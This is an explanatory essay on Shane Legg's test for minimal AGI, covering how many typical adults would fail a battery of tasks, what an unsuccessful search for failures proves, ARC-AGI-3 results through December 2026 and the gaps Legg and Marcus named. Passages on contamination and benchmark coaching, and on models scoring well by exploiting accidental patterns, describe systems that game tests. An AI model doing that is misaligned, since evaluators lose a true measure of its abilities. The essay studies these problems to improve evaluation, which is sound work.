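Real abilities are not independent, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the share of people above the median on all ten abilities rises to 1 in 11. One way to model such scores is to give each person eleven independent random numbers from the same normal distribution, one for each ability and one spare, and subtract the spare from each of the other ten. The resulting scores all have a median of zero, and any two have a correlation of 0.5 because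 they share the spare number. A person is above the median on all ten only if the spare is the smallest of the eleven numbers, which has a 1 in 11 chance.

So ten people in eleven would fail a test that requires only a median result on each task. Each mark is typical, but different people reach different ones. One person remembers names well but gets lost easily, another is the reverse, and the test requires at least a median result in both skills. The failure rate rises as tasks are added. With the same correlation, only 1 person in 3,001 would reach the median on all 3,000 tasks in the earlier invented example.

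If "typical" means the median, nearly everybody would fail Legg's battery of tests. He told Fry that people's abilities are uneven, and that somebody who is very good at languages or music may be less good at something else. Legg rejected a higher bar because many people would fail it, and the same objection would apply to a median standard.

Choosing only tasks that nearly everyone can do helps, and some of Legg's wording to Patel and Fry suggests this approach. If 99% of adults can do each task and failures are independent, about 90% of adults would pass all of 10 tasks, but only 37% would pass all of 100, and about 1 in 23,000 would pass all of 1,000. In reality, failures cluster in the same people, so more adults would pass every task. But clustering does not change the average number of failures, so adults would still fail an average of 30 tasks out of 3,000.

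Legg could reply that people don't have to pass, because we already know that they have general intelligence. We don't know that about a machine, so a strict test sensibly guards against declaring success too early. A machine's gaps are also more worrying in practice, because every copy of a model has the same ones, whereas a person who can't read a map can ask a friend who can. These are good reasons to trust a machine that passes, but weaker reasons to say, as Legg does, that a machine with a single failure is by definition not an AGI.

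The organisers could instead give the whole battery to a sample of adults, count how many tasks each person fails, and allow a machine as many failures as the median person. They would still have to check that the machine's failures were not all of one kind. If they kept Legg's stricter rule, they could still publish the share of adults who passed. If almost none did, one failure would be weak evidence that a machine lacked general intelligence.

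## What a search that finds nothing shows, and whether current systems would pass

A machine passes Legg's test when the people searching for a failure find none. How much that shows depends on where they looked and how likely they were to find a failure if one existed.

Legg needs the search because a high score on a fixed set of tests can mislead. One reason is contamination, where test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data. Marcus raised this against Legg in 2023. AI companies train on huge undisclosed datasets that may include law and medical exams, so outsiders can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or had already seen something close to it. Companies also sometimes train a model for a particular benchmark, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares to coaching a high school student for the SAT.

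A model may also find a shortcut. For example, it might have to judge from photographs which of two cars is really larger. If the larger car fills more of the picture in 80% of the photographs, a model that only compares areas will score 80% without understanding distance. Marcus quotes a 2019 review by Facebook researchers, who saw growing evidence that models exploit accidental patterns like this.

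New questions help with both problems. The model can't have memorised the answers, and a searcher who suspects a shortcut can test for it, for example by parking a small car close to the camera. Kamradt (2025), in *Measuring AGI*, made a similar argument about video games. He is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that sets puzzles for AI systems. Claude had been playing Pokémon in public and sometimes got stuck in one place for three days, even though its training data contained plenty about the game. Kamradt thought that beating 100 games that neither the system nor its developers had ever seen would show much more.

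This only partly solves the problem. A question may stop being new once testers have sent it to a company's servers, and developers can train models on questions of the same type. A model that has trained on hundreds of small puzzle games has less to learn in the next one than a person who has never played any.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose testers could draw tasks at random from everything people typically do. If the machine fails a share p of those tasks, its chance of passing all n tasks drawn is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers who see no failures in n tasks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

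After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so somebody who gives the machine 100 tasks a day could still see a failure every ten days. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tasks without a failure.

The rate also doesn't show whether the machine makes rare slips at everything or completely lacks one ability that only 1 task in 5,000 requires. In the second case, a sample of 3,000 random tasks would miss the gap about 55% of the time.

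Searchers can find such a gap much more easily than random testing would, because they choose which tasks to try. A tester who suspects that the machine loses track of cancelled rules can try 200 varied games with cancelled rules in a week. If it plays them all correctly, its failure rate on games like those is probably below 1.5%. But this result puts no limit on its failure rate for other tasks. If twelve clever people find nothing in six weeks, nobody can calculate a failure rate for ordinary tasks in general from that, because the twelve tried only what occurred to them.

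How much an unsuccessful search shows depends on how often the team would find a gap that exists. Suppose we start out thinking that a machine has a 50% chance of having a serious gap. An unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 9% if the team would find such a gap nine times in ten, but only to about 41% if the team would find it three times in ten.

A month or two of searching without finding a weakness could be strong evidence or very weak evidence, depending on how good the team is at finding them. The organisers could measure this by training a few weaknesses into copies of the machine and counting how many the team finds. Software engineers sometimes plant bugs in a program for the same reason. Natural weaknesses may be subtler than planted ones, so a good result would not prove that the team could find them, but a team that missed most of the planted ones would need more time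 or different people.

Any search will miss some gaps. Morris and colleagues expect these to be too unusual to matter. That is reasonable for one user, but when millions of people use the same machine, someone will run into a one-in-a-million failure every day.

### Referees and repairs

The result also depends on how the testers set up the machine. ARC Prize's third puzzle set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the official software around the model. OpenAI's own version of that software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories so that play could continue. With it, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

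OpenAI's argument is reasonable, though the company had an obvious interest in the conclusion. People remember their earlier thinking as they play a game, so a test that discards a machine's reasoning between moves may underrate the machine. ARC Prize now reports results for both arrangements. Legg's test requires a single verdict, so its referee would have to choose one arrangement, and the fairest choice is probably the one customers will use.

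The machine should also be the same for every task. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got 99% on the public games by running Claude Opus 4.8 first, giving any game with a score below 80 to Claude Fable 5, and keeping the better result. That is a good way to solve puzzles, but in Legg's test somebody would have to build the switch between models into the machine without knowing the scores in advance.

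Developers are poor judges of their own systems. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman said, "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that Brockman was making a claim about history, not reporting a test result. ARC Prize had just measured a nearly perfect score for the same model but declined to call it AGI.

If a developer retrains the machine to fix a failure, as in the card-game example, a second team would have to check the same ability with different tasks. The organisers would also have to repeat the whole battery of tests, since retraining can damage other abilities. If each new search took longer than the last to find a failure, the repairs would probably be making the machine more general.

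### ARC Prize's running search

The ARC Prize Foundation has in effect been running such a search for years. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Kamradt defines AGI as a machine that learns as efficiently as a human. He also says AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise problems that humans can solve and AI can't. This second definition is very close to the second half of Legg's test, but it has no time limit and doesn't require a system to pass a battery of tests first.

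Each of the foundation's puzzle sets has lasted less time than the one before. François Chollet, an AI researcher, made the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. That set lasted about five years. The second set, from 2025, used larger grids and more complicated rules, and The Decoder described both sets as effectively saturated by March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 came out that month, when every leading model scored below 1% on it. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% less than six months later.

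A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means completing every level of every game using no more actions than the human baseline. The figures below are for games that ARC Prize keeps semi-private. They come from Zeng and colleagues for March and July, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for September, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, for December. In the standard arrangement, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other arrangement adds the developer's own memory features.

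| Date (2026) | Model | Standard | With developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Programs in the foundation's public contest have also solved most of the older grid puzzles, and the winning programs can run without an internet connection. Faisal reports that the top score on the second set rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

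The human baseline is fairly demanding. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation originally compared machines with the second-best person, but one unlucky early choice could then ruin a score. It now uses the median number of actions among people who completed the level, which excludes everyone who got stuck.

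According to a passage from ARC Prize that brianpeiris quoted on the forum Lemmy, ten people attempted each game, and a game was eligible if at least two of them completed it. Many games had six or more successes. But people can't typically finish a game that only two in ten complete, so failing it would not count against a machine in Legg's test. Similarly, the average person scored 66% on the second puzzle set, though any five to ten people would usually solve everything between them.

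The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $18 per completed game, so the same money would have bought roughly 1,000 games. Legg's test sets no limit on cost, so an expensive machine could still pass.

Astra's result is strong evidence about one kind of learning, but the search covered a narrow range of tasks. The games have no language, need no general knowledge and follow fixed rules. ARC Prize itself says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Its next set, planned for early 2027, will test whether machines can invent new ideas. If it requires inventions that most people couldn't produce, a machine's failure would count against full AGI but not against minimal AGI.

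### The gaps Legg and Marcus named

Legg and Marcus have both given examples of ordinary things that machines could not do, and these are natural places to start a search.

Marcus wrote in 2023 that people can learn the rules of a game like chess from modest instruction, while language models could not stick to explicit rules. This gap has narrowed most clearly. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra had to work out the rules without any instructions. With OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It kept track of the games in a compact notation of its own. Games whose rules change partway through, or that depend on reading other players, could still be difficult for it.

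Legg told Patel in 2023 that models lacked episodic memory, which lets people learn a specific fact quickly and still remember it the next day. Models had a context window, the text they can work with at one time, and knowledge acquired slowly in training, but nothing in between. Developers have since added external memory. Astra's score rose by 37 points when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the foundation's 2026 prize for papers by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. These methods help within a game, but remembering a conversation a week later, among hundreds of others, is a different task.

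Long-term continual learning, which Legg in 2025 called a weakness of AI systems, is harder still. On the Google DeepMind podcast, he suggested that a system could first store new information in a kind of episodic memory and later train the underlying model on it. A short puzzle game tests only the beginning of this process. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 assessment, and a high ARC score doesn't show that its successors have overcome this weakness. A searcher might teach a machine an invented filing system over three weeks, correct its mistakes, and see whether it improves as much as a typical adult.

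Legg's other example from 2025 was visual reasoning. Models recognised objects well but were unreliable at judging which of two cars was bigger or counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. ARC-AGI-3 tests this poorly because the model receives each scene as a grid of numbered colours and never has to interpret a photograph. DeepMind's contest for everyday questions that models still get wrong suggests the company expects people to find some.

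Streaming video was on Legg's list in 2023, when the leading systems worked mainly with text. Several now accept video, so the basic obstacle has gone. In 2014 Marcus proposed a harder test, in which a machine must watch an original film, summarise it and reliably answer questions about it. He had seen little progress by 2023. Testers would need an unreleased film, because a model could use reviews to answer questions about a famous one.

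Marcus also said that machines were nowhere near typical people at coping with unusual situations on the road. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they use specialised systems, and Legg's test requires one machine to do everything. The physical part of driving would not count, so testers could, for example, show the machine a video of a police officer waving cars through a red light and ask what the driver should do.

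His remaining example was summarising without making things up. This tests reliability, so a few good summaries prove little. By the 3/n rule, a machine would need to write about 1,500 summaries in a row with nothing made up to show that it makes something up less than once in 500.

The ARC results therefore show little beyond how well a system learns small games. A machine with these results might pass Legg's test or fail it in the first week. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" implies weak points, and Legg's rule allows none in ordinary tasks.

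### Failures at professional work

Some of the best-known failures of late 2026 don't count against a machine in Legg's test. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October, Hong and colleagues reported that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the employee standard on any task.

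Most adults would not meet Epoch's standard either, so these results do not show that the models are below minimal AGI. They are more relevant to Ng's test, which uses skilled professionals.

They do suggest where to look, though. The models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Searchers could turn each of these weaknesses into an ordinary task. For example, they might give people and a machine a neighbour's long, rambling letter and ask what she mainly wants. If most adults could tell and the machine could not, that would be a failure in Legg's sense.

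### Legg's forecasts

Legg doesn't think minimal AGI has arrived, but he thinks it is close. In 2023 he told Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The Decoder reported that in December 2025 he gave the same odds for minimal AGI and put full AGI three to six years after that. He told Fry that minimal AGI could take one year or five, but guessed about two.

On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). This deadline may be earlier than the one in his previous forecasts, because "before 2028" means by 31 December 2027, while "by 2028" can also mean by the end of 2028. If he meant the end of 2028 in those forecasts, he has raised the odds and made the deadline a year earlier, so his estimate for the end of 2028 must now be at least 65%.

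The new forecast left about 13 months. If a machine first reached the threshold in December 2027, the forecast would be correct, but a two-month search would not confirm this until 2028.
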